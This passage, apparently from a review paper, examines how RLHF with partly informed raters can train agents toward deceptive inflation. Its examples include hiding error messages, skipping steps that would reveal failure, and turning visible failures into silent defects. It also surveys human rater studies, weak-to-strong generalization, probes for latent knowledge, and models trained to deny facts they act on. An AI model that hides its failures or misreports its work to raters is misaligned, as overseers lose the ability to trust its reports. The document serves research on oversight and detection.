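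In this example, when raters are trusting, the agent that stops shows deceptive inflation, as one would expect, but it also meets the formal definition of overjustification. Its underestimation error and true return are both lower than the best policy's. The underestimation error is lower because the agent has no quiet successes for raters to underrate. The agent has not informed anyone of anything, so the definition is broader than the story of the PhD student suggests.

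The direction of a rating error also doesn't show whether training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which training selects an option that raters underrate and misses the best one, which looks the same to them as a disastrous one. In another case, training selects the best option even though raters overrate it. To find out whether partial observation has done damage, one has to compare the trained policy with an alternative, as the theorem does, rather than only measure how far raters misjudge the trained policy.

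An agent can also learn to hide bad luck, not just its own mistakes. In another example, some runs start badly by chance, and a rewarding step would reveal this to the rater, so training can favour skipping the step.

### What a known belief model can recover

The trouble arises partly because ordinary RLHF interprets ratings as if raters saw everything. If developers knew exactly what raters saw and what the raters believed as a result, they could interpret a high rating as approval of the run the rater imagined, which may differ from the run that occurred.

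Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return this would recover. The beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each possible set of observations and a column for each run. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the list of apparent returns, which the ratings determine up to a constant. Some changes to the true returns don't affect the apparent ones, because gains on some runs cancel losses on others that look the same. These changes make up the kernel of B, written ker B.

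A second source of information is that a return is a sum of state rewards, so not every list of numbers is a possible list of returns. The matrix Γ converts state rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, is the set of lists that can occur. The ratings therefore determine the true return up to a constant and anything in the overlap of ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, ratings from partly informed raters still determine the best policy.

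The ambiguity is not zero in the CUDA task, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If raters consider both cases equally likely, their rating of 11 determines only the average of the two returns. Returns of 21 with suppressed messages and 1 without would then fit every rating as well as 11 for both. With the 50% chance of success used above, a learner that chose 21 and 1 would value hiding errors at 8 and installing openly at −1.5, so it would train the agent to hide errors even with a perfect model of the rater.

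In the NumPy task the ambiguity disappears. Raters cannot distinguish stopping after Python from a quiet success, but the return for stopping follows from three runs that they recognise without doubt:

stopping after Python = stopping at once + installing Python and then failing at NumPy − failing at NumPy straight away

Both sides contain the same state rewards, so they must be equal. The rating of the ambiguous log then reveals the value of a quiet success. If raters have trust 0.1 and rate that log 0.5 points above the known value of stopping, a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points more than stopping.

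Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, giving the learner exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs. They set r = 1 throughout and compared ordinary RLHF with a version given the raters' beliefs. Each result was the same in all ten training runs.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief model | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
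| CUDA, 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.1 | Verbose output | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The belief model restored the best policy in three of four cases, but the theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases. In the CUDA task the ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

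A correct belief model can even lead to worse choices than ordinary RLHF. For example, raters may be unable to distinguish two options that are both worse than a third. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to choose the third, because it also looks best to raters. With a belief model, the learner can infer only the average of the first two returns. If it happens to assign a very high return to the first and a very low one to the second, it trains the agent to choose the first. Choosing among return functions that fit the ratings equally well requires a further principle, such as acting cautiously where they disagree, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

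Nobody would know a real rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a robustness result for cases in which the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

Here ‖G‖ measures the size of the true returns, and Q is a number that depends on B and Γ. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the belief model improves. The accuracy the model needs depends on Q, which can be large when the ratings carry little information about some of the returns.

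In the NumPy task, suppose the true level of trust is 0.1 but developers assume 0.13. They would infer that a quiet success is worth about 3.8 points instead of 5, which is enough, with the payoffs above, to make verbose output look best again. If the true level is 0.9, the same error of 0.03 changes the inferred value by less than 0.2 points and the best policy stays the same. When raters barely consider a possibility, their ratings contain little information about how much they value it, so a slight mistake about their beliefs causes a large error in the inferred value.

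### Beliefs about features

For real agent work, the larger difficulty is writing down the belief matrix, which needs a probability for every possible run given every possible set of observations. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to the open-ended tasks that agents now do. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not hold beliefs about complete states of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about.

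Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. They describe each run by the strength of its features, such as whether the code works or whether the agent deleted anything important. A person gives each feature a weight, and the return is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. The rating is the same sum, but with the strengths that the rater believes are present. This model covers raters who see everything and misjudge it as well as raters who see only part.

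Say that working code has a weight of 2 and deleting important files has a weight of −5. An agent writes working code and deletes the files without the rater noticing, so the rater scores the run at 2. Developers who know what the rater believed can attribute the 2 to the code alone, but they learn nothing about deletion from this run. If they also show the rater a simulation containing only an obvious deletion, the rater scores it at −5, which gives them the missing weight. They can then correct the value of the original run from 2 to −3.

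Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run are a linear combination of the features that raters attribute to what they are shown. Raters can therefore misjudge the difficult runs, as long as they see material varied enough that each feature they care about has a distinct effect on the ratings, and developers know what the raters believed in each case.

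Knowing this is still a lot to require, since nobody has a list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré show that a substitute can be enough if it can represent every return and rating that the true belief model allows and has zero ambiguity. They make a preliminary proposal to build one from the internal features of a large pretrained model. The work is entirely theoretical, and it assumes that people's values are a weighted sum of features. This assumption fails if, for example, a rater minds deleted files only when there is no backup and the model has no feature for that combination.

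### Errors confined to some kinds of work

The results so far assume unlimited comparisons. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers a limited number of labels and raters who are unreliable on only a fraction α of tasks. The argument imagines two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on those hard tasks. On hard tasks the probability that a label favours the better answer is ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. If γ is the average return that a policy loses by being right for the wrong world, then after n labels any learner must expect, in at least one of the worlds, to lose at least

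(γ / 4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

If 1% of tasks are hard and ε is 0.1, this lower bound takes about 2,800 labels to fall to a tenth of its initial value. The paper also gives an upper bound for a learner with an oracle that flags the hard tasks. With the same numbers, about 115 labels on flagged tasks would reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ, but finding those tasks would mean screening about 11,500 tasks.

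This set-up is flawed because labels favour the same answer with the same probability in both worlds. The better answer on a hard task switches between the worlds, but so does whether labels lean towards the better answer or away from it, and the two changes cancel. No learner could therefore tell the worlds apart, however many labels it had and with or without the oracle. The lower bound is still true but much too weak, and the upper bound fails.

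The calculation does fit a different situation, in which labels on hard tasks favour the better answer in both worlds, but only slightly. Each label then carries little information, and collecting more labels solves the problem. The bias Gaikwad describes is instead like the one in the hidden error message case, where extra labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. Flagging the tasks on which raters are unreliable would still help, because developers could check those tasks some other way.

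### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the rater's belief does not change with the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true averages are equal if the rater knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly. In the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, a rater who knew that the agent always tries and always hides its errors would recognise a log with only the drivers as a failure and value it at −5. The apparent average would be half of 11 plus half of −5, which is 3, the true average. A rater who knew that the agent always stops would correctly value the same log at 1. Installing CUDA openly would then correctly score highest.

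Such a rater could judge a policy correctly by calculating what it would achieve, without looking at any of its runs, so the result describes a limit that nobody will reach. The result also requires the same log to receive different scores depending on which policy produced it, which a fixed reward model that scores only what is in the run cannot do. Still, real raters can learn an agent's habits. If people discovered enough hidden failures, raters' suspicion might pass 83%, and training would start to discourage the trick. Whether that happens depends on how often someone discovers a hidden failure, which the model leaves out.

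The condition that observations involve no randomness is more plausible when every rater would read the same log. It fails if software shows each rater a random extract. Suppose a run looks worth 0 in half of the extracts and 4 in the other half. Raters prefer it to a run plainly worth 0 in 74% of comparisons, from which RLHF would infer a value of about 1.05. They prefer it to a run plainly worth 4 in 26% of comparisons, which implies a value of about 2.95. Neither figure equals the average of 2, and no single score fits both comparisons. The central theorem does not apply directly because it relies on RLHF inferring the average apparent return.

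The ambiguity result allows random observations, which are sometimes harmless. In one example, two actions have returns of −1 and 2, and the rater mistakes each for the other a third of the time. The rater knows this and hedges, which shrinks the apparent gap from 3 points to 1. Developers who know the error rate can recover the full gap by undoing the calculation. They could not do this with a hidden error message, which removes the difference between runs completely.

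Real people do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption that they do as optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They support this with an example that applies to any raters who judge by what they see. An agent can choose A, B or C. The results of B and C look identical. C is the best choice, but an attempt at C occasionally produces A's result. If raters prefer how the results of B and C look, training selects B, because B produces that look every time. If they prefer how A's result looks, training selects A, so it does not select C in either case.

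The three-step proof also does not use the formula. It uses only each run's actual value and apparent value, regardless of why they differ. The split into deceptive inflation and overjustification therefore applies equally to raters who see the whole run but lack the skill or time to judge it, as long as a single apparent score describes their ratings. The remedies are harder to extend to these raters, because a model of what raters believe has to account for why they believe it.

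Finally, the environments are tiny. The CUDA task has seven states and runs of four steps, so Lang and colleagues could write out the rater's beliefs in a small table and find the best policy exactly. Real training starts from a model that already favors some behaviors and stops well short of the highest possible score, so it may never find a trick that would raise the score. The reward values are also invented, so a threshold such as 83% applies only to the example. Studies of real raters are needed to measure how often people accept failed work as successful.

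## Studies of people judging agents' work

Experimenters can measure how often people mistake an agent's failure for success by planting an error, or using a task with a known answer, and counting how many people miss the failure. Projects that collect labels on agent runs report how often their raters agree and how long each judgement takes, but they rarely have anything more reliable than the raters to check the labels against.

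### Agreement on results and on causes

Raters tend to agree on whether a run succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students judge 931 runs in which agents operated smartphone apps. Two to four students judged each run independently, with access to a video, the screenshots and the agent's stated reasoning. On average, two students gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

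Raw agreement can mislead when most runs end the same way, because two raters who write "failure" every time will agree perfectly without looking. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second rater labeled 30% of the runs from three agents that operate desktop computers. The raters agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 89.2% of another's. The kappas, 0.86 and 0.77, are closer because the first agent failed so often that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. About half of the smartphone runs succeeded, so the 88.4% agreement on them also corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

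Agreement was lower on a set of web tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, hired raters through the company Browserbase to judge 106 runs, with at least two raters per run. Raters disagreed about the result of 22 runs, and kappa was 0.57. They had to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Reasonable users differ on this. For example, someone who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site may or may not mind if the agent books it through another.

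Such verdicts are outcome labels, judgements of whether the agent completed the task. The same raters also gave process labels, judgements of whether the agent took the right steps. An agent can take the right steps and still fail, for example because it reaches a login page without a password. Raters agreed less about process, with a kappa of 0.45 for a yes-or-no verdict. They also scored the process from 0 to 1, and when Rosset and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as a pass, kappa fell to 0.36. Part of that drop may come from the cut-off, since scores of 0.75 and 0.85 are close but fall on opposite sides of it.

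Finding the step that caused a failure is even harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science read failed runs that averaged 156 steps and looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. In one run, a travel-planning agent mistook nightly room prices for the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different part of the budget but not this mistake.

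The students knew that every run had failed and had a language model's summaries to help them navigate the runs, but two students labelling the same run named the same step only 40.3% of the time. Their choices were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time and more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time, so most pairs either picked nearly the same moment or blamed different parts of the run.

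Agents' work is hard to judge partly because errors tend to surface late. In the failures that Hu and colleagues studied, the median error became visible 17 steps after the step that caused it. One agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3, but the error did not become plain until step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. A rater who notices the false report still has to trace it back through 40 steps that may each look sensible.

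Process labels can be much more consistent if raters answer narrower questions. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each computer task into about nine subgoals before labelling began. They recruited raters with experience of such work, then trained and tested them. For each step, a rater said which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer answered the same questions without seeing the rater's answers, and agreement between the two (kappa) ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the choice of subgoal. This suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere comes from vague questions. But raters who apply a list of subgoals consistently can still overlook a harmful action that isn't on it.

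| What raters judged | Source | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a smartphone task | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 88.4% | about 0.77 (calculated here) |
| Full completion of a desktop task | Hu and colleagues | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Success of a web task | Rosset and colleagues | about 79% | 0.57 |
| Whether the agent's process was right | Rosset and colleagues | about 73% | 0.45 |
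| Which step caused a failure | Zhang and colleagues | 40.3% | not given |
| Whether a step completed a given subgoal | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | not given | 0.94 |

### How long a judgement takes

Raters spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task to produce the consistent labels in *OSWorld-Pro*, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks.

Judging runs in less detail is faster but still slow. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) employed three professionals, each with over ten years' experience in data science and language processing. They needed about 20 minutes for a run by a customer-service agent and about 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. They only checked errors that a language model had already flagged, so judging a run from scratch would take longer. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure similar to kappa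 that can handle more than two raters), but on only 15 runs.

Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that labeling one agent run on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, takes about two hours. An experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task. Judging an agent's work can therefore take longer than doing it, particularly if the rater must also explain what went wrong.

If raters spend 20 minutes on each run, making as many comparisons as the simulated backflip needed would take 600 hours instead of less than one. Developers who cannot pay for that much time have to collect fewer labels or accept labels made more quickly.

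### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. When two people disagree about whether a run succeeded, one of them is wrong, so raters who agree 88.4% of the time can be right at most 94% of the time on average. When two people blame different steps for a failure, at most one is right, so the students who read failed runs named the true cause at most 70% of the time on average.

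High agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy, because raters who make the same mistake still count as agreeing. The raters for AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web agent runs, agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that those raters had labelled successful, and the expert judged that 8 had failed. In one of those 8, the agent was supposed to find the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose one whose picture showed a mobile screenshot.

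Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of about 0.27, but it is the share of accepted runs that were wrong, since all 30 of these runs had been accepted. A false positive rate is the share of wrong results that raters accept.

The share of accepted runs that are failures can differ greatly from the false positive rate, which is the share of failures that raters accept. Suppose raters accept 300 of 1,000 runs, 80 of them wrongly, and are right about the 700 they reject. They have accepted 80 of 780 failures, a false positive rate of about 10%. If they instead accept 800 runs, with the same share wrong and every rejection correct, they have accepted about 213 of 413 failures, or 52%. Re-checking only the accepted runs would find about 27% wrong in both cases, so it cannot establish the false positive rate.

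The share of accepted runs that are wrong still matters for training, because it is the share of rewards given in error. But with a sample of 30, the 95% interval for that share is about 12% to 46%. The expert also worked alone and followed guidelines that Rosset and colleagues wrote, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter definition of success rather than an oversight by the original raters.

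After judging each run alone, the raters hired through Browserbase read an automatic judge's verdict and reasons and could then change their own labels. They changed 34 outcome labels, about one in six, and 31 of those went from success to failure. This is further evidence that the raters had missed problems, but the automatic judge was stricter than they were, so simply deferring to it would have produced the same pattern.

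One rater's account of particular runs is better evidence. In one run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, it applied all the right filters to a search for the cheapest suitable Porsche, then picked a car that was not the cheapest on the page. In a third, it listed services at a parcel collection point that sounded normal but appeared nowhere in the screenshots, and the rater admitted filling the gap with background knowledge. In each case, the agent's work looked competent until the error at the end.

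Ratings of robot videos show the same gap between agreement and accuracy, though less clearly. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated how far each had completed its task. Across all the tasks, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Their correlation with the benchmark's own score was 0.78 for Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for Assistax, where robots care for a patient, and 0.26 for HumanoidBench, which uses humanoid robots.

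The paper's explanation is that success in the last two depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force or forward speed. One robot meant to scratch a patient's arm pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. No experiment tested this explanation, for instance by showing raters the forces. Some of the weak correlation may also come from errors in the benchmark score. On the walking and crawling tasks, scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as trained ones.

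### Planted defects in code

Experiments with known errors avoid this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement of the task.

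The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They handed the work over once it passed the tests and they were satisfied with it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and left the other 43 in the code they handed over. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did, so they could identify where each attempt to check the code had stopped.

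| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a well-aimed check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

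Few people approved the code without checking it. In one task the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Most of those who missed a defect never ran a test of this kind, although they could have.

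The five who misread the revealing output had a different problem, since they already had the evidence they needed. Even excluding the four people who recognised a defect but could not repair it, participants failed to notice 39 of the 71, or 55%.

In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect. Discarding the judgements that people were unsure of would therefore have removed few of these errors.

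Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, but only when each answer was compared with the same person's other answers. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative because they used the scale differently.

The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect on the share fixed.

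Time was a stronger sign of whether people fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap does not show that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the others. People who fixed a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who counted raters' clicks and keystrokes would learn little about how well they were judging.

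Between the third and fourth tasks, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Everyone received the feedback, however, so the improvement may have come partly or entirely from practice. Confidence did not become a better guide to whether someone had caught a defect. In the second half, people who missed one still rated their confidence at 3.94 on average.

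Seeing the agent visibly fail may also have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that half of the study.

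The same team had interviewed 12 other AI users beforehand, and their answers make a short-lived effect plausible. Several said they checked less after a run of good results, when they were in a hurry, or when little was at stake. An agent that is usually right would then get the least scrutiny, so its rare failures would be the most likely to go unnoticed.

The overall miss rate of 61% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task, a difference that had not shown up in the pilot. Six different tasks could have produced a very different average, so the 61% is not an estimate of how often people accept bad code in general.

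The contrast between visible and silent failures depends less on the exact number. Participants could not hand over code that failed the tests, while most silent defects went through. An agent trained on such decisions would get more reward by turning visible failures into silent ones, the pattern termed deceptive inflation in the theorems.

### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

People can run the code an agent writes, but when an agent searches the web to answer a question, they often have only its answer and a record of where it looked. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can browse the web, run code and handle files. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

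In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and supervised it as they liked. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and read a running account of its actions. One task asked how much a family visiting an aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Person and agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

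Many participants said that the account of the agent's actions was too long and repetitive. The second study therefore tried three kinds of summary for runs that had already finished, with the full account still available:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a short text with links to screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the design of the summaries. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study and already knew the system.

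Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer at least partly because the agent's process looked reasonable. They wrote that its steps were logical, or that they would have done much the same. A sensible plan is some evidence of a right answer, but an agent following one can still misread a page or miss a condition, and a summary of the plan doesn't show such errors.

Seeing the process also helped people catch errors, so ignoring it would not have solved this problem. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. With the checklist, some participants felt lost and went back to the full account to see what the agent had done.

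For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the part of the record that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer. Readers can calculate how many right and wrong answers the participants accepted from the published averages.

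| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

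Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting right answers. They accepted 46% of wrong answers with either interface, but they found errors somewhat faster and felt more confident, especially when they were wrong.

With so few people, most of these differences could be due to chance. The time saved in finding errors, the new design's main advantage, has a 95% interval that includes zero. Only the rise in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

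The interface's design may explain that rise. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own record and deliberately kept its mistakes. If the agent had falsely recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The interface made the agent's claims quicker to read and look more authoritative, but nobody had checked them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

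Participants may also have been more careful than they would be at work. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

### From users to paid raters

Participants in these experiments were deciding whether to accept work, as a user would, rather than producing training labels. Paid raters' error rate could be higher or lower. They often have written guidelines and practice runs, and they may see the same agent many times and learn its habits, as the programmers perhaps did after their feedback. But raters usually did not set the task and may not know what the user wanted, and payment per example gives them a reason to hurry. One of the programmers said that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and a paid rater could easily feel the same.

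People's preferences about an agent's behaviour changed when researchers in 2025 primed them with expectations about its ability. This fits the theorems, which model raters as judging by belief as well as evidence. A company could therefore shift its labels by changing what it tells raters about the system they are judging.

The experiments also used an artificial mix of good and bad work. Half of the answers in the last Microsoft study were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks contained a silent defect. An agent that fails less often gives raters fewer chances to be wrong, but it may also make them less watchful. Neither team varied the failure rate to test this.

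Both teams also had people judge one piece of work at a time, whereas many reward models learn from comparisons. Seeing a correct program beside a defective one might draw a rater's attention to the line that differs. If the two differ in many ways, the rater may instead choose the one that is easier to read. Neither experiment measured how often people prefer the defective version.

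## Tests of whether learned evaluators copy raters' errors

When raters accept failed work, the evaluator is trained on wrong labels. Most of the labels are still correct, so the evaluator could learn to judge the work correctly, to repeat the raters' mistakes as the human simulator does, or to do some of both. Measuring how well it predicts the raters' labels cannot show which it learned, because a copied mistake counts as a correct prediction.

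Most tests use labels that are wrong in a known way. Experimenters choose a task whose answers they already have, add a particular kind of error to the labels and train an evaluator on them. They then look at the cases where the label is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the evaluator either repeats the error or gives the correct answer. Because the design needs known answers, the "rater" is usually a stand-in for a human, such as a smaller model or a simple rule.

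### A strong model with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as the rater. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they followed three steps:

1. They finetuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong.
2. They finetuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
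3. They finetuned the same large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling it could reach with good labels.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, while a student that copied the supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover none of it.

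Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, which used the comparisons behind ChatGPT; students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct answers" in this task were people's own choices, so it tested whether a student could match human judgement despite a small model's errors, not whether it could avoid copying errors in human judgement.

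Students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Real students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. Both models may have found the same questions hard, but the way accuracy changed during training suggests imitation as well. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also concludes that too much training on weak labels makes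 the student overfit them.

Other results from the same experiments count against the human-simulator worry. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The added term helped little or did harm on some tasks, particularly when the two models were close in size.

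How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error as well as the number. In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the reproducible ones, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the added errors. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the reproducible ones, as one would expect from the argument for the human simulator.

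### Truth inside a model that answers wrongly

An evaluator that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. Burns and colleagues found a sign of this by training probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict the true answers. The probes were right 72% of the time on average before the network was finetuned and 78% after it was finetuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, so the finetuning had made the true answers easier to recover from its activations.

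A probe is a small version of the reporter in the SmartVault thought experiment and has the same ambiguity, since it may learn to report either what is true or what the model will output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which these differ. They finetuned each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They did this for eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

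In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, where the model's answer and the truth are the same, and then applied them to Bob's hardest questions. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 and one trained on the truth scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference. Without the increase in difficulty, it recovered 89%. This is good evidence that training on easy, trusted cases does not always produce a probe that repeats the model's errors.

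Probes on the model's middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on trusted questions as at its best layer. This rule requires no labels for untrusted cases. The best method recovered 92% of the difference on judging the tone of reviews, but only 40% on science questions.

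A more basic reason for caution is that the same finetuning that taught a model Bob's errors also taught it Alice's correct answers, so the model still had to work out the truth to answer as Alice. A reward model trained only on fallible raters has no comparable set of reliably correct answers to learn from.

Researchers have since tried other ways to draw out knowledge that a model does not report. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. In the techniques that worked best across all their settings, the auditor wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without looking inside the network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal such knowledge, instead of using an external probe.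 *MechELK* (2026) combines several methods for locating knowledge in a network and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Finding this knowledge in a reward model is not enough, however, because policy training uses only the model's score.

### Measurements that a plan can falsify

The quirky models gave wrong answers because of a name in the prompt, whereas in the SmartVault the evidence itself is false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides training data that reproduces this second situation.

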